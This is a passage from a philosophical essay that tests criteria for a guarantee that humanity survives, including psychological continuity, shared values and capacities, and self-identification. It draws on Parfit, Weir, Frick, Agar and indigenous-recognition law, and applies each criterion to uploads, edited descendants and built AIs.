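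The same thing happens if engineers scan a woman's brain and run the result on two computers. If they had used only the first computer, the upload on it would have been her. Starting the second changes nothing inside the first, yet under a strict reading of the criterion she no longer exists. If the survival guarantee promised that present people would go on existing, switching on everyone's backup would count as exterminating humanity.

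Parfit answers that what matters is relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity or both, with any cause, rather than personal identity. Identity is R plus uniqueness, where R holds between one present person and only one future person. Whether R holds uniquely depends on what exists elsewhere, which does not change the intrinsic nature of the woman's relation to the upload on the first computer, so uniqueness can add only a little value. Parfit compares dreading division as death to dreading a drug that would double one's remaining years, except that after division the extra years run at the same time. He thinks division is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits some drawbacks. Both resulting people would want to write the same book, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention.

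A guarantee that protected relation R instead of identity would make the backups harmless, but it would still allow a huge population to consist of copies of very few people. A ruler could copy one willing citizen eight billion times and let everyone else die, and everyone on the planet would still be R-related to somebody who was alive when the ruler gave the guarantee. The guarantee would therefore also have to specify how many different people must carry on.

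### The personal identity dilemma

If identity does not matter, it may seem odd to want to survive as an upload. Weir (2024) turns this thought into an objection in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, published in *Philosophy*. He contrasts an intuitive view, on which personal identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact that seems to need something like a soul, with a revisionary view, on which it consists of psychological or physical continuities. Transhumanists want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy a better life. Weir argues that this makes sense only on the intuitive view, because only then does one's own future existence have the importance we normally give it. But they also think uploading would preserve them because it preserves a pattern, which makes sense only on the revisionary view, so their case relies on two incompatible theories.

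Weir considers several responses. Ernest Sosa imagines a lover of cubes who learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. This person should start valuing such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Likewise, Sosa argues, if identity turns out to be unbranched continuity, we should value that. Weir answers with someone who prizes amethyst for its magical power to prevent drunkenness and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. It would be reasonable for this person to value amethyst less. Mark Johnston would keep the ordinary importance of identity and extend our self-concern to copies in a few bizarre cases, but Weir points out that these are the cases transhumanists propose to bring about. David Lewis holds that if someone is going to divide, two people have shared the one body all along, and both survive the division. Weir replies by supposing that the second computer is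 later destroyed. One of the two people then ceases to exist while somebody continuous with that person lives on in the first computer, so caring about continuity is still different from caring about one's own existence.

Whether the dilemma works depends on what Parfit showed. On Weir's reading, if the revisionary view is correct, "you should not place any value on your future existence". Parfit claims less in the chapter on division, where he says that identity matters mostly because relation R is present, and that R without uniqueness would keep at least most of its value. Identity and R go together in ordinary life, so someone who wants to be alive next year wants something worth having. An upload who is never copied would have it too.

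Weir has better support in a 1982 paper by Parfit. On Weir's reading, Parfit holds that our concern for the continuities should be modest compared with our usual concern for ourselves and should shrink as they weaken. This is compatible with the chapter on division, since division could be about as good as ordinary survival if ordinary survival is worth less than we suppose. But then the discount also applies to someone who goes to bed tonight hoping to wake up tomorrow, so it gives that person no special reason to refuse an upload. The dilemma weakens the transhumanist rhetoric that death is the supreme evil, but it seems to do much less damage to the claim that uploading would be about as good as staying alive.

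One of Weir's conclusions does carry over to a survival guarantee. People who value the continuities for their own sake should want strong ones, and so prefer changes that leave character and memory mostly intact. An upload that rewrote itself into a superintelligence within days would keep little of what they valued. Weir himself would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than by uploading on these terms.

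### The generations objection

However, Weir's children would not count. A newborn has none of its parents' memories or intentions, so there are practically no direct psychological links between them. Nobody alive now is psychologically continuous with anyone from 1850. If humanity survives only when its people do, then the humanity of 1850 is extinct, and having children does not stop humanity from gradually dying out.

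Suppose that one ruler forbids all births and uploads everybody alive, while another lets people live, have children and die as usual for three hundred years. By the psychological criterion, the first ruler fully keeps the promise, but the second breaks it when the last of the original people dies, even though billions of unmodified humans are still alive. This false exclusion is worse than any that the lineage criteria produce.

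The objection does not depend on biology, because a digital-born person has the same kind of mind as the uploads but is no more psychologically continuous with anyone now living than a baby is. The criterion protects a fixed group of about eight billion people, which nobody else can join.

Its defenders can say that they only meant to explain what it takes for a person to survive, and that humanity also survives if these people leave successors of the right kind. That is sensible, but it leaves the original question of which successors are of the right kind to some other criterion.

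### Adding upbringing and culture

A more promising repair is to count more kinds of links between generations. Parfit often compares persons with nations, and Weir quotes him as saying that the survival of a nation consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. Nations outlive their citizens. On this model, humanity continues because generations overlap and children inherit languages, skills, beliefs and unfinished projects from the people who bring them up.

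Some of these links resemble the ones that hold within a life. If any cause will do, a belief that passes from a mother to her daughter counts as a belief that somebody continues to hold. But the links between two people are much weaker. Parfit notes that forming a firm intention gives him some control over his own future, whereas he cannot normally get another person to do something merely by intending it. Parents and children would have far fewer than half the links that normally hold from one day to the next within a life, so the repair has to lower the threshold a long way or use a different measure.

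A lower threshold would also include the built AI. Engineers could train one on everything people have written and then teach it in conversation for years, and it would have absorbed more human culture than any child. If upbringing makes a newborn one of us, it is hard to see why it would not do the same for this AI. Also requiring biological parents would exclude the AI, but only by making lineage a criterion again.

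The repair also wrongly excludes some cases. Suppose a plague kills all the adults, and machines raise the surviving infants without any human language or history. Most people would say that humanity had narrowly survived, although its culture would have ended. And a baby who dies at a week old has learned almost nothing but is plainly one of us. Cultural transmission may therefore help to decide whether a whole population carries humanity on, but it cannot be a test that each member has to pass.

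### Minds of the same kind

Another way to include newborns is to ask what kind of thing we are rather than whose life a being continues. On what Sauchelli calls the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, and we last as long as enough of our mental life stays connected. A child grows into such a being without having to continue anyone's life.

Sauchelli joins this approach to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does, not by the material it occurs in. A conscious AI whose memories and plans were connected as ours are might then count as one of us. He suggests that superintelligent ones might be our "exceptionally gifted brethren". In one of his scenarios, an engineered pandemic kills every member of *Homo sapiens* through no fault of the AIs that remain. He thinks supporters of the functionalist version may have reason to see this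 as at least better for humanity than an extinction that left nobody.

He does not endorse the conclusion, because he doubts that consciousness like ours is possible in digital form. But that doubt would exclude uploads too. If computers can have minds like ours, then on this reading of the criterion an upload of somebody's grandmother and an AI with no connection to her are equally human.

### Continuation by degrees

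A recent theory tries to measure the connection instead of asking whether it exists. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats a self as a pattern of information that many beings can carry to different degrees. He developed the theory mainly for AIs, which engineers can copy, pause and merge, and then applied it to people. A rational agent, on his view, should add up the wellbeing of every being, weighted by how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries:

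S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c(i) is its connectedness to the agent, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplified version, the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, and the beings that hold a piece divide the credit for it equally.

Suppose Ana's pattern has 100 equal pieces and her husband also holds 20 of them. Ana gets full credit for 80 pieces and half credit for 20, so she scores 0.90 and her husband scores 0.10. If engineers make an exact copy of Ana, two beings share 80 pieces and three share the other 20. Each Ana then scores about 0.47 and the husband about 0.07, so the total is still 1. Deleting either Ana immediately after the copying restores the original scores. Hendrycks compares this deletion to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. But once the two copies have lived different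 lives, deleting one destroys something that nobody else holds.

This gives a more graded answer to the generations objection. Hendrycks estimates connectedness for an illustrative person at 0.577 for the person themselves, 0.093 for a spouse and 0.085 for an only child, so the child still carries about a seventh as much of the pattern as the parent does. But information degrades whenever anyone passes it on, so the connection fades over the generations, and Hendrycks expects beings a million years from now to share little or none of our pattern. The objection therefore still applies to a guarantee that is meant to last, only more slowly. His partial remedy is a community's pattern, made of its laws, shared memory and mutual trust, which new members come to carry as they join in its life.

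The figures rest on hours and decay rates that Hendrycks says are guesses, but their ordering still matters. A companion AI that has shared someone's life for years scores 0.070, provided it is sentient, while a stranger from the same culture scores less than one part in a hundred billion. These scores may be a reasonable guide to whom a person should care about. They were not meant to define humanity, and Hendrycks opposes replacing people with masses of generic AIs. Used as a criterion for humanity's survival, however, they would make the companion AI a better continuation of us than almost any human being. Because shared information earns less credit, distinctive people would also count for more in humanity's survival than ordinary ones, and a promise made to everyone should not do that.

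### How the six cases come out

The table sets out three versions of the criterion and adds an ordinary baby as a check. Every "yes" for a digital mind assumes that the mind is conscious.

| Case | Continuity with someone now alive | Continuity, or upbringing by those who have it | Same kind of mind as ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baby born later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edited descendants | No | Yes, if we or our successors raise them | Yes, if they still think much as we do |
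| Scanned upload | Yes, if enough links survive the scan | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual upload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital-born person | No | Yes, if uploads or humans raise it | Yes |
| Merged mind | Yes, for each member whose links survive | Yes | Probably |
| Built AI | No | Yes, if people raise it | Yes, if functionalism is true |

Only a strict continuity requirement excludes the built AI, and it also excludes the baby. The merged mind qualifies because relation R, unlike identity, can hold between many people and one later mind, so a billion people could all carry on in a single mind.

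The edited descendants fail the strict version because they are new people, however much or little editing has changed them. An adult alive today who rewrote every gene in her body would pass if she kept her memories and character, but her daughter, born later with the same genes, would fail.

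## Recognisable human values and capacities

The mother might not mind that result very much. She would not expect her daughter to remember the mother's childhood, but she would probably hope that the girl loved people, understood jokes, argued about fairness and wanted to know where her family came from. If a whole population of edited descendants did all this, many people would say that humanity had clearly survived, without asking about genes or memories. Their criterion would be that humanity survives as long as there are beings who recognisably share human values and capacities.

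### What humans can do

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy lives are better than fewer. The other, which he defends, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so sustaining it is the appropriate response to its value. He locates this value in human capacities. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he lists complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and a sense of history, but not bodies or ancestry.

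His own case of successive generations, each unaware that anyone had lived before, suggests that the sense of history matters more than its place at the end of the list implies. People in such a generation could still talk, reason, sing and treat each other well. But nobody could finish a building that their grandparents had begun, put right an old injustice or learn from a mistake made before they were born. These are things that generations do together, so a criterion based on capacities has to cover populations over time as well as individuals.

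In the case Finneron-Burns calls the Stupid Virus, a virus spreads across the world and removes people's ability to reason. Their family lines continue and they still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or music, or discover anything. She adds that people might reach the same state by depending too heavily on technology. She concludes that humanity would not survive, even though humans would. Parfit describes people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and Finneron-Burns thinks they should regard this outcome as no better than extinction.

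Her verdict is convincing only if the damage is permanent. If the victims' grandchildren recovered, nobody would say that humanity had ended and started again. The comparison with extinction is also too harsh unless achievement is all that counts, since the victims might still enjoy food, sunshine and each other's company. Like upbringing, the capacities on Frick's list cannot be required of every person, since a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia would not meet the requirement.

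Frick also thinks that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state. Finneron-Burns points out that this leaves it unclear whether humanity would end if flourishing stopped, or would continue without its value. Under a survival guarantee, humanity should count as continuing. Otherwise a tyrant who made everyone miserable could claim that humanity had ended and the guarantee no longer applied.

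### Recognisable in what sense

"Recognisable" could mean that successors share particular values with us, that they reason about values as we do, or that we could make sense of them. We can check each meaning against history. Nearly everyone agrees that the people of the year 1000 and people today belong to one continuing humanity, so a good test should count us as recognisable to the people of 1000.

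Around the year 1000, Iceland's assembly met to decide whether the island should become Christian. According to Ari Thorgilsson's twelfth-century history, everyone had to accept baptism, but people could still leave unwanted babies outdoors to die, eat horsemeat, and sacrifice to the old gods if there were no witnesses. Most people now would be horrified by the first permission and puzzled that the law mentioned horsemeat. The assembly would have been just as shocked by a marriage between two women, or by a country where anyone could say in public that there was no god.

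The two sides would still share some values. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) grants that human beings throughout history have valued the security of their societies, some flourishing for themselves, their own children and, to a degree, people outside the tribe. He says nobody has ever defined this minimum well, finds a great deal of diversity beyond it, and thinks some clashes of values within modern societies are permanent. This makes it hard to draw up a list of particular values. The Icelanders would recognise us by a short list, but elephants might satisfy most of it too. A longer list that included religious freedom and equality between the sexes would exclude most of the humans who have ever lived.

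A shared way of reasoning is a better test. According to Ari, the lawspeaker who decided the matter in Iceland argued that if people divided the law, they would also divide the peace. Anyone who has negotiated a compromise can follow that argument. We no longer use some medieval methods, such as testing guilt by making the accused carry a hot iron. But medieval people gave reasons and sometimes changed their minds, and Ari says the Icelanders withdrew the permission to abandon babies within a few years. This test lets values change enormously but rules out a machine that pursues one fixed goal whatever anybody says to it. It is close to Ord's definition of humanity as the beings who respond to moral reasons.

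In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) explains that people may prefer different tests of survival because they want humanity to survive for different reasons. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists will look for mental and physical similarity to people now, and will exclude radically alien descendants. Someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the future can accept alien successors, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". That depends on whether we could ratify the transitions from us to them, especially the changes in values.

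Ratification is attractive but very demanding if it requires the earlier people to agree. The Icelanders might have come to accept the protection of babies, since they soon did. It is hard to imagine them accepting open unbelief, however patiently someone explained it, because they would have thought their descendants were damned. Values have changed through conquest, fashion and plague as well as argument, so we might fail the test ourselves if every change had to come about for good reasons.

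Intelligibility is a weaker requirement. In about the year 1000, Sei Shōnagon, a lady at the Japanese court, listed things she hated, including the visitor who keeps chattering when one is in a hurry. Readers still laugh at the list. An essay published by Berfrois finds the same closeness to people of the past in the jokes on Pompeii's walls and barstools. It concludes that longtermism, the view that gives priority to the far future, should make keeping humanity human as central an aim as preventing extinction.

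But in these cases we are recognising people in the past, whereas a survival guarantee would require present people to say in advance which successors they could make sense of. Sei Shōnagon might have taken a telephone for sorcery, but after a few years here she would surely have recognised much in our lives, including the annoying visitors. So whether we are intelligible to her depends on how much explanation she gets. With none, we would fail the test, and with enough, even a friendly alien might pass it. Very intelligent descendants might also understand us perfectly while we understood little of them, much as a five-year-old cannot follow her mother's worries about tax, but that alone would hardly put them outside humanity.

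A shared way of reasoning is the best of the three tests of whether a population continues humanity, because it does not require anyone to hold particular opinions and does not depend on how quickly an observer learns. But we could learn very little from it about what the successors would use their reasoning for.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar's deepest worry about enhancement is that it could cut people off from what humans value. As Blackford quotes him, he approves of moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings. He rejects radical enhancement, which improves them far beyond those levels. His benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

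Agar starts from what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. He thinks that human beings should judge enhancements by human standards. He accepts that the desire for longer lives and sharper minds is human, but thinks radical enhancement might promote some human values at the expense of others. A mind that could see every consequence of every chess move, for example, would have no reason to play chess. Agar predicts that people who did not age would develop an extreme fear of death and might lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

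He adds that radical enhancement is a transformative change, one that alters the standards by which a person judges their own life. Someone might choose it foolishly and be glad of it afterwards, because they would be judging by their new values. This matters for drafting a survival guarantee because a ruler could not show that humanity had survived a change by asking the changed people whether they were satisfied.

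Blackford replies that Agar relies on a richer set of universal human values than anyone has established. Such a set, if it existed, might well include dissatisfaction with human limits, and it need not include a wish to remain human. He also doubts the predictions about ageless people, who might still fall in love and have children with ordinary people. Our present values include some openness to having different ones, and people make transformative choices all the time. Children want to grow up, although this will change what they care about, and adults become parents, soldiers and doctors.

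He concedes that radical enhancement differs from parenthood in that the first people to try it would have no role models, whereas would-be parents can look at other parents. He therefore recommends moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock. He also thinks enhancement should not damage the mutual empathy that holds people together, because cooperation could break down if humans and posthumans did not empathise with each other.

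Blackford's reply succeeds against the claim that we should always refuse enhancement, but it does less to answer Agar's worry when the enhanced people are our descendants. Someone who decides to become a parent consents to a change in their own values. A child enhanced before birth never had the old values, so she loses nothing. The people who do lose something may be dead before it happens, but they can still care about it beforehand. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who sees a close connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. His examples are singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. If our descendants would find all of these pointless, we have some reason to regret that now, even if they would be happy and reason better than we do.

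### Machines with human values

Scheffler's examples all involve human activity, but singing and joking don't obviously require a human body or human parents. Finneron-Burns imagines conscious machines that are cultured, make discoveries, feel emotions and have plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". If only capacities and achievements matter, humanity would continue in these machines, so the built AI counts as humanity surviving. It may even do better than some humans by this standard, since it could know our history in detail and regard it as important, whereas Frick's isolated generations would not know that there had been any. Anyone who thinks the isolated generations are still closer to us must believe that something besides capacities matters.

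Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should engineer our own extinction in favour of artificial creatures. He starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He claims that one way to do this may be to replace our species with something better, and he thinks it plausible that we will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, had already called for people to build intelligent machines and then bring about their own extinction, which he considered the best thing that could happen to humans and to the rest of life on Earth.

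Shiller's argument is doubtful where it moves from future generations to replacements. The first principle persuades most people because they think of their own grandchildren, who will exist and whom we could help or harm. Shiller applies it to creatures who will exist only if we decide to make them, and who would take the grandchildren's place. Someone can accept a strong duty to leave a good world to whoever comes next without accepting any duty to choose the successors who would enjoy it most. This objection will not persuade utilitarians who count possible lives equally, but few people who asked for a survival guarantee would share their view.

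Under a criterion of values and capacities, a ruler could carry out Shiller's plan and deny that humanity had ended. The engineers could give the creatures a love of music, an interest in justice and a respectful curiosity about the people who used to live there. The creatures would then satisfy the guarantee even if no human beings remained. The plan would fail the criterion only if the engineers found that some quite unhuman mind had a better life and created that instead, perhaps a mind content with an empty room.

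Finneron-Burns also argues that people who care only about what humans can do should perhaps spend less effort delaying extinction, since it is almost certain eventually, and make sure that machines are ready to carry on with science, art and flourishing.

### Would a condition of inheritance help?

Adding a requirement that successors inherit their values from us would exclude beings who resemble us by accident, such as distant aliens who happen to love music and argue about justice, but it would not exclude the built AI. Engineers would probably give the AI human values by training it on human writing, which is at least as direct as the way a child in Lagos might acquire a taste for Beethoven. Requiring successors to have grown up among people would not exclude it either, because people could bring up an AI, as the discussion of links between generations showed.

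Another possibility is to look at how the successors took over. Courts in many countries do not let murderers inherit from their victims, and a guarantee could similarly exclude any machine that had killed or dispossessed the people it learned from. This would exclude the AI that Lavazza and Vilaça describe as a "super-successor" even though it had wiped us out. It would not exclude Shiller's replacement if everyone agreed to it and nobody died early. The requirement Mogensen describes, that we could ratify changes in values, has the same gap, because a machine that copied our values exactly would leave no change to ratify.

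Requiring human parents would make lineage a criterion again and exclude every upload, which people who favour values and capacities usually want to include. They could instead require that a successor either was once a biological human or has a mind derived from people who were. A digital-born person whose parents were uploads would qualify. But an AI trained on the writings of millions of people also has a mind derived from theirs, though less directly, so they would have to specify how direct the derivation must be. Requiring inheritance therefore narrows the criterion without giving a clear reason to include the digital-born person and exclude the AI.

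### Humans with unfamiliar values

Suppose that in the year 2500 there are ten billion people, none with edited genes or artificial parts. They were born in the usual way and could have children with us, but their culture has changed so much that they find privacy disgusting, feel no special affection for their own children and regard art as a waste of time. If humanity is defined by a particular set of values, it has ended, even though ten billion members of *Homo sapiens* are alive.

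This is a false exclusion, and it could be dangerous. People who hold power have often described their enemies as less than human, and a guarantee with a list of required values would give them a legal way to do so. Even a ruler with no enemies might decide that the only way to keep the promise was to stop values from changing, by controlling what children learned and what adults could publish. Blackford notes that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war.

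The economist Robin Hanson has argued in debates about AI that descendants' values have always drifted from those of their ancestors, so people who fear AI because its values will differ from theirs should have the same fear about their own distant descendants. We are the result of past drift, and we do not think that humanity ended somewhere between the Icelandic assembly and now.

Hanson's point about changing values counts strongly against any test that lists particular values, but it gives much less reason to accept machines as our successors. If humanity continued from the year 1000 to the present although its values changed, something else must have connected the generations, most likely birth, upbringing and an unbroken common life. An AI with strange values was not born to anyone and might never have shared a life with people. Past drift is therefore a good reason to be tolerant of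 our great-grandchildren, whose connection to us does not depend on their opinions. That drift was also slow enough for parents and children to argue about it, which may matter.

A test based on reasoning avoids most of this trouble. The people of 2500 would pass if they could explain why they had given up art and could also listen to someone who disagreed. The victims of the Stupid Virus would still fail. But if a ruler's policy destroyed a population's ability to reason, that population might lose the guarantee's protection when it most needed it, so the guarantee would have to forbid inflicting such damage.

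### What passes

This criterion depends much more on what the successors are like than on how they came about. Edited descendants qualify as long as they can still reason, argue and care about things in ways related to ours. The oyster-like creatures do not qualify, because editing has removed those abilities.

This view treats scanned and gradual uploads alike. Mogensen imagines billions of emulated minds with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours, and asks whether they would not still be human in some meaningful sense. They would be, provided they were conscious. If they were not, the result would be normative extinction. Uploads with very different lives might be harder to judge. Finneron-Burns supposes that uploads in robot bodies would feel no physical pain, and after a few centuries they might not see what was admirable about risking injury to save a stranger. A digital-born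 person qualifies on the same terms as an upload, which is an advantage of this view over psychological continuity.

The merged mind is a doubtful case. It could reason, remember history and write music, but Finneron-Burns includes social relationships in what humanity consists of, and a mind alone on its planet would have nobody to befriend, forgive or argue with. It might understand friendship and forgiveness from memory but be unable to practise them.

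A conscious AI with human values passes every version of the test, whether or not that version requires it to have inherited them. But its place in humanity would depend entirely on its character. If engineers replaced its human values with others, it would stop being part of humanity until they restored them.

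## Self-identification and recognition by others

People usually still belong to a family or a nation after they have changed a great deal. A woman who left Denmark at twenty, forgot most of her Danish and came to dislike the country might still call herself a Dane, and her cousins in Aarhus would probably agree. Humanity might be the same sort of group. If so, it survives as long as some beings regard themselves as human and carry on the human story, which means at least treating our past as their own. People already do this when they say that "we" invented writing or landed on the Moon, although almost none of them took part in either.

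A guarantee worded like this would leave people free to change their genes, bodies and opinions. No official could tell a population that it had stopped being human while its members still considered themselves human.

### The species that exceeds its limits

In the best-known version of the story, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicts in *The Six Epochs* that human thinking will merge with technology until there is no distinction between human and machine. He calls the resulting world "still human" because, he argues, humans are by nature the species that tries to push its bodies and minds past their present limits. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he is now even more confident and expects us to extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045.

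Kurzweil's description of humans as beings who exceed their limits is a poor test of who is human, though it would imply that we cannot lose our humanity by exceeding them. An AI that overran the Earth to make paperclips would pass the test because it would be extending its reach, while a village of contented people who wanted nothing more than they had would fail. Kurzweil could reply that the AI is not part of human history, but then the test would be belonging to that history instead of ambition. He also reassures those who fear a loss of humanity by promising that technology will match and then exceed the best human traits, which is an argument from values and capacities.

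Ray Kurzweil writes that the pace of change will seem to rupture human history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. The enhanced would presumably see one continuous history. If self-identification is the criterion, humanity survives as long as the enhanced consider themselves human, but it is unclear whether their own view should be enough.

### How institutions decide whether a people continues

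Governments and international bodies have long faced a smaller version of this problem when deciding whether a people that existed centuries ago still exists. These decisions concern land, law and self-government, and nobody's humanity is in doubt, so the rules don't settle who is human. They do show how much weight institutions have given to a group's own claim about its identity, and what else they have required.

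Convention 169 on indigenous and tribal peoples, adopted in 1989 by the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, makes self-identification a "fundamental criterion". It also requires an indigenous people to descend from those who lived in the country at the time of conquest or colonisation, or when the present borders were set, and to have kept at least some of its own institutions. In *Standard-Setting Activities*, Daes (1996), chair of the UN's working group on indigenous populations, says that self-identification deserves great weight but is not sufficient. She thinks the convention leaves one objective test, whether the group is distinct, and one subjective test, whether it chooses to stay distinct. The choice matters because a state can make people distinct against their will by giving them a special legal status. The objective test presumably matters because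 a group could otherwise choose an identity that has no basis in fact.

José Martínez Cobo, who studied discrimination against indigenous populations for the United Nations in the 1980s, went further towards self-definition, holding that indigenous peoples must decide for themselves who is indigenous and that no state may interfere with their power to determine their members. His reason was that others had taken their land and attacked their languages, laws and customs. Daes later remarked, as quoted by the Asia Pacific Forum, that indigenous peoples "have suffered from definitions imposed on them by others".

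Even so, Martínez Cobo's working definition requires more than a claim to be indigenous. Communities must have a "historical continuity" with the societies that existed on their territories before invasion and colonisation. They must also consider themselves distinct, be in a non-dominant position, and be determined to pass on their lands and identity to future generations. One or more of several factors can establish continuity, including occupation of ancestral land, common ancestry, culture and language, so people whom governments have driven off their land can still qualify. José Bengoa, a member of the working group, still thought the continuity requirement was dangerous, because many indigenous people had been forcibly removed or lived in cities but had kept their identity.

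United States law is stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Federal Acknowledgment of Indian Tribes* (2015) set seven criteria for a group that wants the federal government to acknowledge it as a tribe:

- Sources must have identified it as an American Indian entity on a substantially continuous basis since 1900.
- It must have been a distinct community since 1900.
- It must have kept political influence or authority over its members since 1900.
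- It must supply its governing document, or describe its procedures and its rules of membership.
- Its members must descend from a historical tribe.
- Most of them must not belong to a tribe that the government already recognises.
- Congress must not have ended or forbidden a federal relationship with the group.

Self-identification is only one kind of evidence for the first criterion for US federal recognition of a tribe, which is that the group has been identified as an American Indian entity. Until 2015, that evidence had to come from outsiders. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Acknowledgment of American Indian Tribes* (2015) explains why the department began accepting a group's own records. Some commenters on the draft rules pointed out that outsiders had relied on folk beliefs about "Indianness" and that persecution had forced some groups into hiding. Others objected that a tribe's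 existence should not rest on its own assertion. The department called a tribe's continued view of itself "essential", but it kept the other criteria and required the records to date from the period they describe, so that nobody could invent a past for the group later. By then, it had approved 17 of the 51 petitions it had resolved. According to some commenters, no group had ever failed on the identification criterion alone.

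Some commenters called the descent requirement a racial test. The department answered that it requires descent from a political body, and uses that descent to approximate who belonged to the tribe before 1900. Ancestry here is evidence that a community has continued.

The rules on community could apply well to uploads. Evidence of community includes marriages, shared work, rituals and social ties, and cultural patterns have to be "more than a symbolic identification". The rules also exclude groups formed in recent times, unless the group is an existing self-governing community that has only changed its form by becoming official. If a town of five thousand people uploaded together, and its marriages, council meetings and disputes continued inside a computer, its residents could argue that their town had only changed its form. Five thousand AIs that engineers switched on last year could not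 argue this, even if they all claimed to be human.

### Why the claim is cheap

In New Humanist's *Return of the Native*, the anthropologist Adam Kuper describes a UN meeting of indigenous peoples in Geneva where a self-styled delegation of South African Boers asked to take part. They said that they too were indigenous and that the new African National Congress government threatened their traditional culture. The organisers threw them out. The delegates could have pointed to a language, a distinct culture and three centuries of ancestors in the country, and they may have sincerely thought of themselves as a separate people. But they could not claim continuity with the societies that existed before colonisation, because their ancestors were the colonisers.

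*Rightwingers hijack indigenous indaba* (Koch, 1995) reported that right-wing groups were trying to use the UN initiative for their own political ends. They planned a rally to bring Boers and Zulu nationalists together with Bushmen, who have as good a claim to be indigenous as anyone in southern Africa. Self-identification alone would not have distinguished the Bushmen's claim from the others'.

The government of Bangladesh told the working group that a procedure based on self-identification could defeat its own purpose. A government may have its own reasons for objecting, and some indigenous representatives from Asia wanted a formal definition because their governments denied having any indigenous peoples. Daes reports that the working group relied on indigenous organisations to object to improper claims, and thinks this succeeded on the whole.

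An AI could make the claim far more easily than the Boers did. An AI trained on human writing has processed the words "we humans" many times and may repeat them without meaning anything by them. Developers train chatbots to say that they are AIs, and could use the same methods to train them to say that they are human. The words would then be evidence of little except the developer's choice. If self-identification were enough, a ruler could replace humanity and still keep the promise by ordering machines that called themselves human.

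Requiring sincerity would not solve the problem, because engineers might one day build a conscious AI that sincerely believed it was human and grieved for ancestors it never had. A Danish child, too, believes she is Danish because her family told her so, but her family also brings her up among Danes, which is a large part of what makes the belief true. The AI's makers might have given it the belief without anything that would help make it true.

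Ribot Hatano, another member of the working group, raised a more basic difficulty. Indigenous organisations had resisted a definition but repeatedly said that there were about 300 million indigenous people in the world, and he asked how they could have arrived at that figure without some criterion. Similarly, a rule that humans are those who regard themselves as human does not explain what "human" means. The best answer is that it refers to a particular historical group, the people alive now and those who came before them. Successors who say that they are human are claiming to belong to that group, and they could be wrong, so self-identification is evidence that humanity has survived but is not sufficient on its own.

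### Descendants who reject the label

The opposite failure occurs when people who plainly descend from us reject the name. By 2400, edited descendants might use "human" only for their ancestors and call themselves something else. If they still looked after our graves and told their children about us, it would be absurd to say that humanity had ended because they no longer called themselves human. The American rules avoid this mistake by counting a collective identity that has lasted more than fifty years as evidence of community, regardless of changes in name.

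Descendants who reject the past as well as the word "human" are harder to judge. If they burned our books, taught their children that we were vermin and denied any connection with us, someone who cares mainly about the human story could reasonably say that it had ended. But a daughter who disowns her parents is still their daughter, and these descendants would still be linked to us by an unbroken line of human parents. A ruler should not be able to end humanity by teaching a generation to despise its ancestors. Self-identification, like upbringing and reasoning, can be a test only for whole populations, because babies cannot identify themselves as human.

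### Recognition on both sides

Under Martínez Cobo's rule for individuals, a person belongs to an indigenous people if she identifies herself as a member and the group accepts her as one. A claim that others must accept is harder to fake, because the claimant does not control whether they accept it.

It matters a lot who those others are. In 968 the Pope sent a letter to Constantinople that called the ruler there emperor of the Greeks and the German king Otto emperor of the Romans. The Byzantines, who called themselves Romans and whose state descended without a break from the ancient empire, imprisoned the messengers. They were right to think that the Pope could not end their history by refusing to call them Romans.

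Daes also discusses the more recent case of Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman who was denied the right to live on the Tobique reserve under Canadian law because she had married a non-Indian, even after the marriage broke up. The UN Human Rights Committee found that this violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her group. Daes reads the decision as implying that she had remained a member, and notes that there was no evidence that the band objected to her return. She still considered herself a member, and her people apparently did too, although the state did not recognize her as one. A survival guarantee should similarly depend on recognition by existing members rather than by whoever holds power.

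Acceptance by members cannot be a condition everyone has to meet. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal drive visitors away and may have no idea of humanity as a whole, yet they are as human as anyone. If acceptance decided the matter, a prejudiced judgment could also become true just because people held it. A family that refused to believe an upload was their father would make him a stranger by doing so. Mutual recognition works better for admitting newcomers whose status is in doubt, with anyone born to human parents belonging from the start. If existing members rejected a newcomer, that would be a reason to look more closely at the case, but it would not settle it.

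Most of the people who decide whom to recognise as human might eventually be altered themselves. Suppose that eight billion edited people and uploads regard one another as human, while ten thousand unmodified people on an island accept none of them. If the majority decides, any large population whose members regard one another as human will count, including a population of machines that has replaced us. If the islanders decide, they can veto everyone else's claim to be human, and when the last of them dies, nobody will be left to judge new claims.

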